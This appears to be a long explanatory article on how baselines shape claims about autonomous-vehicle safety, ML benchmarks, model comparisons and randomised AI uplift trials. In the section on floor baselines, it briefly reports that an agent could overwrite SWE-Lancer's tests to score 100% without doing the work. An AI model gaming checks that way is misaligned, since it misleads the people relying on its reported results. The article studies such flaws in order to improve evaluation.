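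The human crash rate may be too low a baseline for Waymo if its cars do a larger share of their driving late at night, when crash rates are higher. Researchers can't adjust for this because the human mileage data are annual averages, which can't be matched to the hours when taxis work. In the IIHS study, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human crashes.

### The same crashes against other human rates

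Every row of the table uses Waymo's 182 injury crashes and 271.3 million miles, and only the human rate changes. The second row uses the rate from *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues), the company's peer-reviewed paper on its first 7.1 million miles.

| Human rate | Injury crashes per million miles | Expected crashes | Waymo's reduction |
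|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, 2026 | 3.77 | 1,023 | 82% |
| Kusano and colleagues | 2.80 | 760 | 76% |
| Teoh and colleagues, corrected for unreported crashes | 2.19 | 594 | 69% |
| Teoh and colleagues, uncorrected | 1.49 | 404 | 55% |

The last row is biased against Waymo because it includes every alleged injury for Waymo but only police-reported ones for human drivers. A reader who accepts the under-reporting correction but doubts the reweighting can reasonably use the 69% figure, though it is approximate because it comes from slightly different cities and earlier years. The gap between 69% and 82% is about twice the width of the range that chance variation produces.

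### Newer cars and insurance claims

Waymo's cars are also newer than the average car on the road, and newer cars have better safety equipment. The company does not adjust its human crash rates for this, but its study with the insurer Swiss Re accounts for it. They compared insurance claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with those of human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the results.

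| Human comparator | Fewer property-damage claims | Fewer injury claims |
|---|---|---|
| All drivers | 88% | 92% |
| Drivers of the newest cars | 86% | 90% |

The two-point change implies that drivers of the newest cars had roughly 20% fewer injury claims than drivers in general. When a reduction is already near 90%, even a much safer baseline lowers it only slightly. If the human crash rate Waymo uses as its baseline were also 20% lower, the reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82% to 78%.

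Insurance claims avoid some of the problems with police reports, since people who want compensation have a reason to file them. But they measure something different, because a liability claim depends on who may have to pay as well as on who crashed. The study's data come from outside Waymo, but Waymo employees worked on the study, so its analysis is not fully independent.

### Is the average driver too easy to beat?

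The human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) objects in its title that this standard is too low. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. In simulations, it does compare its system with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the road.

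Teoh and colleagues regard both comparisons as legitimate. The average is the right baseline for estimating the effect of replacing a typical trip with a driverless taxi, but it cannot show that Waymo drives better than a careful person. Suppose impaired and distracted drivers accounted for half of human crashes but a tenth of the miles. The crash rate for everyone else would be about 2.1, and Waymo's rate would be 68% lower than theirs. To match Waymo, careful drivers would need to crash less than a fifth as often as the average.

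Professional drivers in the same city would be another demanding baseline. Chen and Shladover's *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared Waymo's early driverless service in San Francisco with Uber drivers there, but did not establish a clear advantage for Waymo on the limited data then available. Waymo says no public source covers professional drivers' crashes and mileage across a wide range of outcomes.

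Driverless cars also have an advantage unrelated to driving skill, because an empty car has nobody inside to injure. Of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, 31 involved empty cars. Of those 31, 19% caused a known or possible injury, compared with 45% of the crashes in which the car was occupied. Waymo points out that its injury figures include people outside its cars, and that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside. Airbag crashes show a similar reduction, which suggests that empty seats explain only a small part of the 82% reduction.

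### Too few miles to judge deaths

Waymo says it has not driven far enough to detect a difference in fatal crashes, and it does not report them separately. Human drivers in the IIHS study had about 0.022 fatal crash involvements per million miles. At that rate, they would have been in about one fatal crash over the 50 million miles Waymo drove in the study, so the fact that Waymo had none is weak evidence that its rate is lower.

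Human drivers would be expected to have about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. One fatal crash or none would be a statistically significant improvement by the usual standard, but two would not. *High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, provides human rates for 50 urban areas that researchers can use as driverless mileage grows.

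For now, the closest measure combines deaths with serious injuries. Waymo reports 95% fewer of these crashes, about 3 against an expected 58. The company needs police reports to classify them and marks a case "unknown" if it has not obtained the report in time, so 3 may be an undercount. Twice as many would still be about 90% fewer than expected.

### Who chose the methods

Waymo employees developed the company's human crash rates and the reweighting, and they have an obvious interest in the result. The main safeguard is that anyone can download the crash lists, mileage and human data and redo the calculation. *RAVE checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) also sets out standards for such studies, which Waymo staff wrote with researchers from IIHS and universities.

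The IIHS study is stronger evidence than Waymo following a checklist, because the IIHS researchers chose different methods and still found that Waymo had 68% fewer crashes overall and 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. However, they had to rely on Waymo's mileage data. The 81% figure also excludes seven Waymo crashes in which injuries were unknown. Counting unknown cases as injury crashes for both Waymo and human drivers lowers the figure to 75%.

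These results apply only to Waymo. Its competitors publish little or no mileage, so outsiders can't calculate comparable crash rates for them. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids using mileage by comparing the mix of crash types for driverless and human-driven cars. This can show which situations cause trouble for a system, but a company whose cars crashed twice as often as human drivers in every situation would have the same mix as human drivers.

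## Simple methods, rival methods and earlier models as baselines

Most AI research compares a system with other software rather than with people. The baseline may be a program that guesses, a simple statistical method, a competitor's system or an older version of the same model. Researchers usually choose, tune and run the baseline themselves, so they can unintentionally make it too easy to beat.

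### Systems that guess or do nothing

A floor baseline is the score of a system that guesses, does nothing or ignores the input. It can be far above zero. Guessing on a four-option multiple-choice test scores 25% on average. Minhas, Asif and Ben-Hur (2019), in *Ten ways to fool the masses with machine learning*, give the example of a disease that 2% of people have. A program that calls everyone healthy is right 98% of the time but never finds a patient. A useful test that found 18 of the 20 patients in every thousand people but raised 28 false alarms would have an accuracy of only 97%.

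AI agents, which carry out tasks through software tools, can also score points without doing anything. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, examined τ-bench, in which an agent deals with customers of an airline or a shop. In 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks, the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The right response is to refuse, so the benchmark counts these tasks as passed if the agent leaves the records unchanged. An agent that only returns empty replies therefore scores 38% on the airline tasks, while an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o scores 35%.

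A normalised score takes the floor into account:

normalised score = (model − floor) / (reference − floor)

The reference can be a perfect score, a human baseline or the best published result. A system that matches the floor gets 0, and one that matches the reference gets 1. With a perfect score as the reference, the GPT-4o agent gets (35 − 38) / (100 − 38), or −0.05, on the airline tasks. An agent that scored 70% on both sets of tasks would get 0.52 for the airline and 0.68 for the shop.

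This correction can also understate an agent's ability. An agent that correctly handled half of the possible airline requests and half of the impossible ones would have a raw score of 0.50 but a normalised score of 0.19. Reporting the score on possible requests separately is better, because the do-nothing agent gets none of them right.

The floor also depends on which tricks researchers think to try. τ-bench checks some answers by looking for the right text anywhere in the reply, so an agent that prints the whole database passes another 2% of the airline tasks. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could overwrite the tests and score 100% without doing any of the work.

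### Hiding the information that should matter

Researchers can build a stricter baseline by hiding the part of the input that a system is supposed to use. Koyun (2026), in *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, applied this to models that predict the difference in outcomes between the treatment and control arms of a clinical trial. The easiest baseline to beat always predicts the average difference in past trials. Koyun added a version of each model whose input left out the drug being tested but still included the disease, the outcome, the eligibility criteria and whether the control arm received a placebo.

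The table covers 878 comparisons with yes-or-no outcomes, from 655 trials. The two middle columns show how much of the easiest comparator's squared error each model removed. The last column shows how much of the drug-blind version's error disappeared when the model was given information about the drug.

| Model | Drug hidden | Drug shown | Gain from seeing the drug (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
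| Trained on a public trial registry | 30% | 21% | −0.12 (−0.21 to −0.05) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46% | 57% | 0.20 (0.08 to 0.31) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29% | 35% | 0.08 (−0.01 to 0.17) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 36% | 40% | 0.08 (0.00 to 0.15) |

All four models seem to predict treatment effects when the baseline is the average. But the registry-trained model did better without information about the drug, so it had probably learned which kinds of trial find large differences rather than what the drugs do. Sonnet 5 did use the drug information. When Koyun swapped the two arms, Sonnet 5's prediction changed sign in 86% of the cases where it had predicted a clear difference.

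Sonnet 5's gain of 0.20 may be too low, because the rest of a trial's description reveals a lot about the drug. A language model that saw only the drug-blind version guessed the type of drug correctly 45% of the time, compared with 2% by chance. The gain may also be too high, because Sonnet 5 could have read some of the results during training. Koyun could check for this only with Llama, using 217 comparisons from trials that finished after its training data ended. The gain there was 0.01, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.12, which is too wide to settle the question.

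A similar check is possible in graph learning, where methods make predictions from items and the links between them. Graph methods can be compared with an ordinary neural network that uses the items but ignores the links. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* reports that on Cornell, an old and widely used dataset, the best known result from such a network beat every other method in 57.3% of the papers with results on that dataset. This comparison puts older papers at a disadvantage, since the best result without links may have come later. The finding also suggests that the links in Cornell contain little useful information. If so, even an excellent graph method could not demonstrate its value on this dataset.

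### Simple methods that papers leave out

A system can do far better than guessing and still add little to a simple method. Minhas and colleagues imagine a basic classifier that is right 95% of the time and a complex one that is right 97% of the time. A paper that reports only the 97% makes the complex classifier look responsible for all of that accuracy. If guessing is right 50% of the time, the basic classifier already achieves about 96% of the complex one's improvement over guessing.

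Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, checked how often this happens in leading journals. They took 36 prediction tasks for which papers in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals had used new deep-learning methods. They asked Claude Opus 5 to write a reasonable baseline program for each task, in five independent attempts. Each program had 30 minutes to run on ordinary processors, could not use pretrained models and had no access to the test answers.

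The normalised score measures how much of the gap between a trivial predictor and the published deep-learning model a baseline closes. The trivial predictor might always give the average value or the most common category. Across the 36 tasks, Claude's baselines closed a median of 95.5% of this gap and a mean of 85.7%. In 12 studies, the median baseline matched or beat the published model.

The trivial predictor's score matters when judging a simple method. In one of the tasks, predicting how chemicals change gene activity, the trivial predictor's answers had a correlation of 0.862 with the true values, and the published model's had 0.973. A simple method that reached 0.92 would have 95% of the published model's score but only 52% of its improvement over the trivial predictor.

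The share of the gap can also make a real improvement look trivial. In the example from Minhas and colleagues, the complex classifier accounts for only 4% of the improvement over guessing, but it cuts the error rate from 5% to 3%, which means 40% fewer mistakes. That reduction could be well worth having in a cancer test.

Ellington and colleagues use "simple" broadly. Of the 157 programs that produced usable predictions, 47 used the deep-learning library PyTorch and 85 used gradient-boosted trees, a strong standard method for data in tables. So the study shows that a new method often predicts little better than what a language model can put together from standard parts in one attempt, but not that science can do without deep learning.

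Claude could read documentation that gave the published score for most tasks, which may have helped it decide when to stop improving. This probably doesn't explain much of the result. In a separate experiment on nine tasks, the baselines still recovered a median of 88% after the researchers removed that documentation and masked scores in the papers' text. Of the 180 attempts, 23 failed to produce usable predictions. Counting them as zero lowers the mean to 79.6% and leaves the median at 95.5%.

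The count of 12 studies is less certain. Ellington and colleagues compared their baselines with published scores instead of rerunning the deep-learning models, and some tasks differed slightly from the originals. These differences could change whether a study with a close result is counted among the 12.

Deep learning had a clear advantage on some tasks. The baselines recovered less than half of the gap on six tasks, all of which used raw data such as genetic sequences or the positions of atoms. But they came close to the published model on several other tasks with the same kinds of input. A model that predicts no better than a simple baseline may have other uses, such as helping scientists understand a process. Claims that a tool explains what happens inside an AI model also need to be tested against a simple baseline.

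### Weak rivals

Researchers may choose the right rival method but run it under worse conditions than their own. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, looked for this problem in research on fluids such as air and water. Conventional programs solve the equations for a fluid's motion by dividing space into cells and time into steps. Researchers have trained neural networks to approximate these solutions faster.

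McGreivy and Hakim set two rules for a fair comparison between a machine-learning method and a conventional method for solving an equation. The methods must be compared at equal accuracy or equal running time, and the conventional method must be an efficient one for that equation.

Equal accuracy matters because a conventional program can also give up accuracy for speed. In a two-dimensional flow simulation, doubling the width of the grid cells leaves a quarter as many, and the program can often take time steps twice as long, so the calculation takes about an eighth of the time. Doubling the width three times makes it roughly 500 times faster. If researchers time the finest version of the program against a network that is only as accurate as the coarsest version, they may report a 500-fold speed-up that the conventional program could have achieved just by using larger cells.

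Efficiency matters because some conventional methods are orders of magnitude slower than others on the same problem. A network that beats a slow conventional method may still be useless to an engineer who already has a fast one.

McGreivy and Hakim searched for papers published up to April 2023 and found 76 that claimed a network outperformed a conventional method. They judged that 60 of these (79%) broke at least one rule. They reran comparisons from ten papers with stronger baselines, and the conventional method outperformed the network in seven. In one heavily cited paper, a network that had been 1,000 times faster than the original baseline was only 7 times faster than the stronger one. In another, the network's 24-fold advantage became a 10-fold disadvantage.

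The figure of seven out of ten is not an estimate for the whole field, because the sample was mostly highly cited papers on fairly simple problems. The 79% is more representative. It relies on the judgement of two specialists, but they gave a paper the benefit of the doubt when they were unsure whether it had broken a rule. Both figures describe one field a few years ago.

Selective reporting makes the problem worse, because readers mostly see speed comparisons in which the network is faster. McGreivy and Hakim also looked at 60 papers on a type of network that researchers already knew to be slower than conventional methods. Only 5 of those papers mentioned relative speed in their abstracts, compared with 61 of the 76 papers in the main group.

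*A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* gives a more recent count. The 67.1% mentioned earlier is the share of papers with at least one clearly low score for an existing method, not the share of baselines that were weak. The 885 papers contained about 31 results each, so if low results were scattered at random, 67% of papers would include one even if only 3.5% of all results were too low. The true share of low results is probably higher, because they tend to cluster in the same papers. On one dataset, it reached 29.6%.

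In 38.5% of the cases, the gap was large enough that using the better published value would have moved the rival method at least halfway to the best known result on that dataset. A new method that looked much better than such a rival might be only slightly better, or no better at all.

The audit has its own biases. It used language models to collect the results, and two scores under the same name may come from different test conditions. It also compared each result with the best earlier value, which may have been partly due to luck, and did not adjust for the thousands of comparisons it made. Low results were less common on a group of datasets with a maintained public leaderboard, where authors can easily look up a rival's best score.

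### First place on a leaderboard

Calling a system "state of the art" compares it with the best rival known, and usually means that it has the highest average score over a set of tasks. Oh (2026), in *Position*, argues that readers also take the phrase to imply a lead of meaningful size, wins on most of the tasks and a ranking that does not depend on a few of them.

Oh tested these expectations on ten public leaderboards by comparing every pair among the top models, usually 20. To pass, the higher-ranked model had to have an average lead of more than 0.2 times the standard deviation of its lead across tasks, win more than 60% of the tasks, and stay ahead without the 20% of tasks that favoured it most. About 52% of the 1,702 pairs failed at least one of these requirements. The share ranged from 39% on a general-knowledge test for language models to 75% on a forecasting benchmark.

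Suppose a new model beats its rival by 5 points on three tasks and loses by 1 point on seven others. It leads by 0.8 points on average despite losing most of the tasks, and removing two of its three wins would put the rival ahead. The new model is the better choice for someone whose work resembles those three tasks, but most other people would do better with the rival.

Testing on more tasks may not help. On the general-knowledge test, the failure rate was about the same whether Oh used 7 subjects or all 57. The failure rate was highest among the top ten models, where most state-of-the-art claims arise.

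A pair can fail because the benchmark mixes very different tasks, even if every score is accurate. Failing one test out of three is also weak grounds for calling a lead fragile. Oh accepts that an average may be all a busy engineer needs. The proposed remedy is modest and requires no new experiments. Authors would write that a model "ranks first on this benchmark" and add how many tasks it won.

### Newer models against older ones

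A company that announces a new model usually compares it with its predecessor. The two scores may come from different prompts, tools, amounts of computing power or numbers of attempts, even though the company can run both models under the same conditions.

ARC Prize's two set-ups for its puzzle games, described earlier, show how much the surrounding software can affect scores. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 7.6 points higher than GPT-6 Astra in the standard set-up, but only 0.1 points higher with the software that preserved the model's reasoning. Comparing the old model's score in the standard set-up with the new model's score with that software would show a gain of 37.3 points, most of it due to the software.

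Giving a new model more attempts than the old one can also inflate its apparent advantage. A model with a 40% chance of solving each problem on each try will solve about 92% of them at least once in five tries. If a developer gives the new model five tries and the old one a single try, the new model will score 52 percentage points higher even if the two are identical. In practice, the gap would usually be smaller, since a model fails some problems on every try.

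Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured how much a score varies when only the test conditions change. They tested small open models on mathematics tests, including the 2024 AIME competition. The version they used has only 30 problems, so each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points.

| What changed | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
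| Random variation between runs | Standard deviation of 5 to 15 points |
| Temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are | Up to 15 points |
| Another sampling setting, called top-p | Up to 8 points |
| The computers running the model | Up to 8 points |
| The testing software | Usually 1 to 2 points |

Lowering the answer length limit also lowered scores, because models ran out of space before finishing. Published papers differed on these settings. Some developers averaged 64 runs and allowed about 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer, while others reported one run with a limit of 3,000. Scores for large models on longer tests should vary less than this.

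Hochlehnert and colleagues retested models that other teams had trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. They ran every model on the same software, with settings suited to each. The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10% to 15% on several tests for their three models. In the retest on AIME 2024, the model they started from scored 28.7%, and the three trained versions scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%. None of these gains was significant.

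Some gains survived. DeepScaleR, trained from the same starting model, scored 8.3 points higher than that model on AIME 2024 and 8.0 points higher on AIME 2025. But in a separate analysis of AIME 2024, its lead shrank from 9.0 points with one attempt to 0.6 with five and 0.2 with ten. The starting model could already solve nearly as many problems if it had enough tries, so the training mostly made it more reliable. That reliability is more valuable to someone who needs a single dependable answer than to someone who can check ten answers automatically. The lead of another model, S1.1-7B, which learned from worked examples instead, grew from 5.7 points with one attempt to 13.5 with ten.

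In a 2025 blog post, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning. Most of the papers reported a score for the starting model that was well below the one its developer or an independent test had published. Even after training, several models scored below the published figures for their starting models.

One of the seven papers, *Spurious Rewards*, reported that the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on the MATH-500 test when trained with random rewards, and 28.8 points when rewarded for correct answers. The paper put the model's score before this training at about 49%, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3%. Against that higher baseline, random rewards added only about 6 points and rewards for correct answers about 14.

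Those smaller gains are not exact either, because the two scores now come from different test conditions. Better settings might have raised the trained model's score too. A proper check would run both models under the same settings, but the trained models were not available to download. The evidence shows that the original gains are unreliable, but not how large the true gains are. Prabhu also worked on the Hochlehnert study, so the two critiques are not fully independent. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on similar surprising results, still described it as unclear when such results hold.

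Part of the problem is that the starting point was often a base model, which has learned only to continue text plausibly. *Position* (2025), a paper on testing such models for reasoning (unrelated to Oh's), describes one that gave a wrong answer and then explained why it was wrong, as a textbook might. Software that reads only the first answer would mark this as a failure of reasoning. Training can raise the score simply by teaching the model to put its answer where the software reads it.

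Developers usually also release an instruction-tuned version of a base model, trained to answer questions and follow directions. This is often the model people would otherwise use, and it can be much harder to beat than the base model. The table uses the MATH-500 scores from Hochlehnert and colleagues.

| Model after reinforcement learning | Score | Against the base model | Against the instruction-tuned version |
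|---|---|---|---|
| LIMR | 76.5 | +12.2 | −6.4 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 76.9 | +12.6 | −6.0 |
| Oat-Zero | 79.4 | +15.1 | −3.5 |
| Open Reasoner Zero | 83.9 | +19.3 | +6.8 |

The comparison with the base model is the right one for researchers who want to know what their training did. Someone choosing a model needs the last column, where only Open Reasoner Zero, which started from a different base model, comes out ahead. The order can change on other tests. On AIME 2024, Oat-Zero scored 28.0%, compared with 15.7% for the instruction-tuned version.

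Copying an old score can also make a new model look worse than it is. OSWorld tests agents on computer tasks, some of which use live websites. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to those sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in its web-browser section, which lowered one agent's score there by 28 points. An older agent tested before the changes would have an advantage unrelated to ability. The same problem can arise when a company compares the safety scores of successive models.

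### The cost of a fair comparison

Authors have a reasonable defence for some weak baselines. Tuning every rival as thoroughly as a new method may mean training dozens of models, which few university groups can afford. Expertise is also scarce, and McGreivy and Hakim acknowledge that even people with years of experience find it hard to predict which conventional method will be fastest on a given equation. They advise authors to consult specialists, explain how they chose the baseline and admit any doubt about it. They also think reviewers should not reject a paper just because its method failed to beat a strong baseline, which would remove one reason for choosing a weak one.

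The work involved is a weaker excuse for leaving out simple methods now that a language model can write a good one in a single attempt. It is also a weak excuse when the difference lies in test settings, because no model has to be retrained. Trying 11 temperatures on 30 problems, with ten runs each, takes 3,300 answers, which is manageable for a small model but could be expensive for a large one that reasons at length.

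Using identical settings for every model can put some models at a disadvantage. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models did worse without the prompt format they were trained on, while some base models may do better without one. They recommend finding the best settings for each model separately and then keeping them fixed across tests.

Closed rival models are harder to use as baselines because outsiders cannot retrain them or inspect their settings, and may have only a published score. Outsiders can still run their own system under the conditions the competitor described, with the same number of attempts and the same tools. If the competitor did not describe its conditions, the comparison supports only a tentative claim.

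Where full tuning takes too much compute, authors can give each method the same number of trial configurations and report that number. Otherwise the method with more trials has more chances to get a high score by luck. If 200 configurations of a new method are all equally good, and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best will score about 2.7 points above their average. Comparing that score with a single run of an equally good rival will typically make the new method seem almost 3 points better.

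Oh warns reviewers against routinely asking authors to "add more baselines", because this pushes researchers to chase small leads over other methods instead of explaining what is new in their work. One well-tuned rival method that is relevant to the claim is usually more informative than ten run with default settings.

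## Trials that compare people with and without AI

A model can outscore every other model on a benchmark and still be little help to the people who use it. They may ask it the wrong questions, accept its mistakes, or spend longer checking its output than doing the job themselves would take. To measure the benefit to users, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without an AI tool, then compare how the two groups do the same work. They call the difference uplift and the group without the tool the no-AI arm.

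"Uplift" can be negative, even though the word suggests an improvement. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, OpenAI has used the word for a new model's gain over an earlier version, while the UK AI Safety Institute uses it for the help that AI might give to people who want to cause harm.

### What "without AI" can mean

In a hypothetical trial, people with a new AI tool complete 60% of the tasks. The table shows what the trial's result would be with each of four different control groups.

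| What the controls have | Tasks they complete | Uplift | AI users' success rate divided by the controls' |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 20% | 40 points | 3.0 |
| Web search | 40% | 20 points | 1.5 |
| An older AI model | 50% | 10 points | 1.2 |
| Their usual team and software | 65% | −5 points | 0.9 |

The seller could truthfully claim that the tool triples people's success, even though it would slightly lower the success of staff who already work in teams. Ratios are especially sensitive to a weak control arm. If people with no tools completed 10% of the tasks instead of 20%, the ratio would double from 3 to 6, while the uplift would rise only from 40 to 50 percentage points.

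Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running such trials, and found that control arms vary just as widely in practice. Some trials limit controls to basic web search or software without AI, while others give them human experts to consult. One interviewee pointed out that programmers had autocomplete long before they had AI assistants, so a trial of an assistant always measures a gain over some earlier tool.

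### METR's trials with programmers

The nonprofit METR ran one of the best-known trials of this kind. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports on 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether the programmer could use AI. Because they randomised tasks instead of people, each programmer served as their own control, and differences in skill between programmers could not distort the result.

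The trial measured the change in working time:

change = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

Programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%. A survey with no control arm would have suggested a clear benefit.

The raw difference in time was 34%. Becker and colleagues adjusted it to 19% because the tasks done with AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by forecasts the programmers made before the tasks were randomly assigned.

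This was a demanding baseline for AI, since the people working without it knew their code extremely well. AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. Earlier trials found speed-ups of 56% and 21%, but they used tasks set by researchers, such as writing a very basic web server, where nobody had years of relevant experience. Becker and colleagues warn against applying their result to new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI could save a lot of time. The trial also used tools from early 2025, mainly the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and current models are much more capable.

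METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) published the results that February in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* and warned that they were unreliable. METR (2026) gives separate estimates for the ten programmers who returned from the first trial and the 47 new ones.

| Trial | Programmers | Change in task time with AI (interval) |
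|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% (+2% to +39%) |
| Follow-up, returning programmers | 10 | −18% (−38% to +9%) |
| Follow-up, new programmers | 47 | −4% (−15% to +9%) |

Both follow-up estimates suggest a time saving, but both intervals include zero. Some people online nevertheless announced an 18% productivity boost, according to the blog commentary *METR’s developer productivity research* (2026). That claim leaves out the interval and 47 of the 57 programmers. The 18% is also a reduction in time, not an increase in output, and someone who finishes the same work in 18% less time does 22% more work per hour.

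### The tasks missing from the no-AI arm

METR believes the true benefit was probably larger than the follow-up's estimate. Programmers had to submit each task before learning whether they could use AI for it, and in surveys 30% to 50% of them said they withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20.

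Suppose a programmer has ten equally long tasks. AI would cut the time by 5% on six of them and by 50% on the other four, for an average saving of 23%. If the programmer submits only the first six, the trial will find a saving of 5%, even if everyone follows the rules, because randomly assigning the submitted tasks to be done with or without AI can't account for the tasks left out.

A growing share of programmers also avoided the trial because they did not want to do half of their work without AI, so those who expected the most from AI were the least likely to join. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made this worse. Some participants were less likely to finish the tasks they were assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they abandoned the slower tasks, the remaining ones would make working without AI look faster than it was.

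METR describes its estimates as a likely lower bound on the benefit for these programmers. That is plausible, but it depends on the programmers having correctly predicted where AI would help. In the first trial, they were badly wrong about how much it helped overall. If their expectations were unrelated to the real savings, holding tasks back would not bias the result. Other problems could bias it in either direction. Programmers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took, and some produced work of different quality with and without AI. The follow-up is therefore weak evidence that AI had started to save these programmers time, and it gives very little indication of how much.

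One way to avoid the problem is to give everyone AI and compare two models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which everyone spent eight hours making the same program run faster, using either Anthropic's Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Because the task was fixed, participants could not hold any tasks back. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

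This design measures the speed-up over an older model, not over no AI. If people with Opus 4.6 worked 1.5 times as fast as people without AI, the speed-up from Fable 5 over no AI would be about 2.7 times. If Opus 4.6 made no difference, it would be 1.8 times. The pilot's data don't show which case is true, so its result should not go on the same chart as the 2025 trial's.

### When people know which arm they are in

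People in an AI trial nearly always know whether they are using a chatbot, whereas participants in a drug trial often can't tell whether they are taking the drug or a dummy pill. People without a chatbot may change their behaviour because they know they don't have one. The guidelines for AI evaluation trials list several ways this and other problems can distort the comparison. The table shows the direction of each distortion when AI does help.

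| What goes wrong | Measured benefit of AI |
|---|---|
| Controls feel they are missing out and make less effort | Too large |
| Controls work harder to prove they can manage without AI | Too small |
| Controls secretly use AI | Too small |
| AI users share what they produce with controls | Too small |
| AI users also get training or a better way of organising the work | Usually too large |
| Controls who struggle most drop out | Too small |

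The last row contradicts the guidelines, which give an example where the weakest participants leave the no-AI arm and state that this inflates the effect of AI. It should shrink the effect, because the participants who remain in that arm are more skilled on average and set a higher baseline.

Discouraged control participants are the closest equivalent of people on a therapy waitlist who put off changing. Control participants who try harder bias the result in the opposite direction, and a trial may contain both kinds of people. Researchers can check for these reactions by asking participants in both groups how much effort they made and by recording how long they actively worked. If a trial reports neither measure, readers can't tell which reaction was stronger.

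Secret use of AI shrinks any measured difference between the groups, whether AI helps or harms. In METR's first trial, reviewers found forbidden AI use in 3 of 54 screen recordings (about 6%). Programmers also chose not to use AI in 16% of the recorded tasks where it was allowed. If those shares hold for all the tasks, programmers used AI on 84% of the tasks where it was allowed and 6% of those where it was forbidden, a gap of 78 percentage points instead of 100. Dividing the trial's 19% slowdown by 0.78 gives a slowdown of about 24% on tasks where permission determined whether programmers used AI. Secret use therefore cannot explain why AI looked unhelpful in that trial, and correcting for it makes the result slightly worse for AI.

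One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees expected much more cheating in these trials than in drug trials, where controls usually can't get the treatment. Paying participants for good results makes a trial more realistic but also gives controls a reason to cheat by using AI. Some researchers offer an amnesty at the end, so that people can admit to this without losing their pay and the researchers can exclude their data.

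Trial designers are responsible for any differences between the arms other than the AI. If only the AI users receive a structured workflow, nobody can tell how much of their advantage came from the workflow. The guidelines recommend giving the control group the same interface with the AI features switched off, much like the sham apps used in trials of digital therapy.

Expectations can affect the AI users too. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports a small randomised study in which AI agents helped researchers reproduce the computations behind 20 published papers more quickly. All five participants were co-authors of the study and knew when they were using AI. The co-authors acknowledge that this could have influenced how they worked, and published detailed logs of the sessions for others to check. Expecting AI to help does not guarantee a favourable result, however, since METR's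 programmers expected to save time with it but took longer.

### Does AI help novices in a biology laboratory?

Uplift trials also inform decisions about dangerous uses of AI. Here the relevant measure is marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people could do without it. A larger effect means more danger, so a weak control arm exaggerates the risk rather than the product's benefits. If the controls had no internet access, the measured effect would include help that a search engine already gives. The opposite mistake may do more harm, because controls who secretly used AI would make it look safer than it is.

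In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether large language models (LLMs) help beginners with laboratory work related to producing viruses. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked without human guidance. All of them could use the internet, and 77 of them, chosen at random, could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

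The researchers took unusual care over the control arm. They blocked its access to chatbots and to AI summaries in search results, and the two arms worked in separate spaces. Everyone had the same four hours of training in using AI before random assignment. In a final survey, 4 of the 76 controls admitted to using AI in no more than a quarter of their sessions, and excluding them changed none of the conclusions. The two arms reported similar effort and frustration throughout, so there is little sign that the controls gave up or tried especially hard.

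The main outcome was success in all three core tasks. Four people in the AI arm (5.2%) achieved it, compared with five (6.6%) of those with only the internet.

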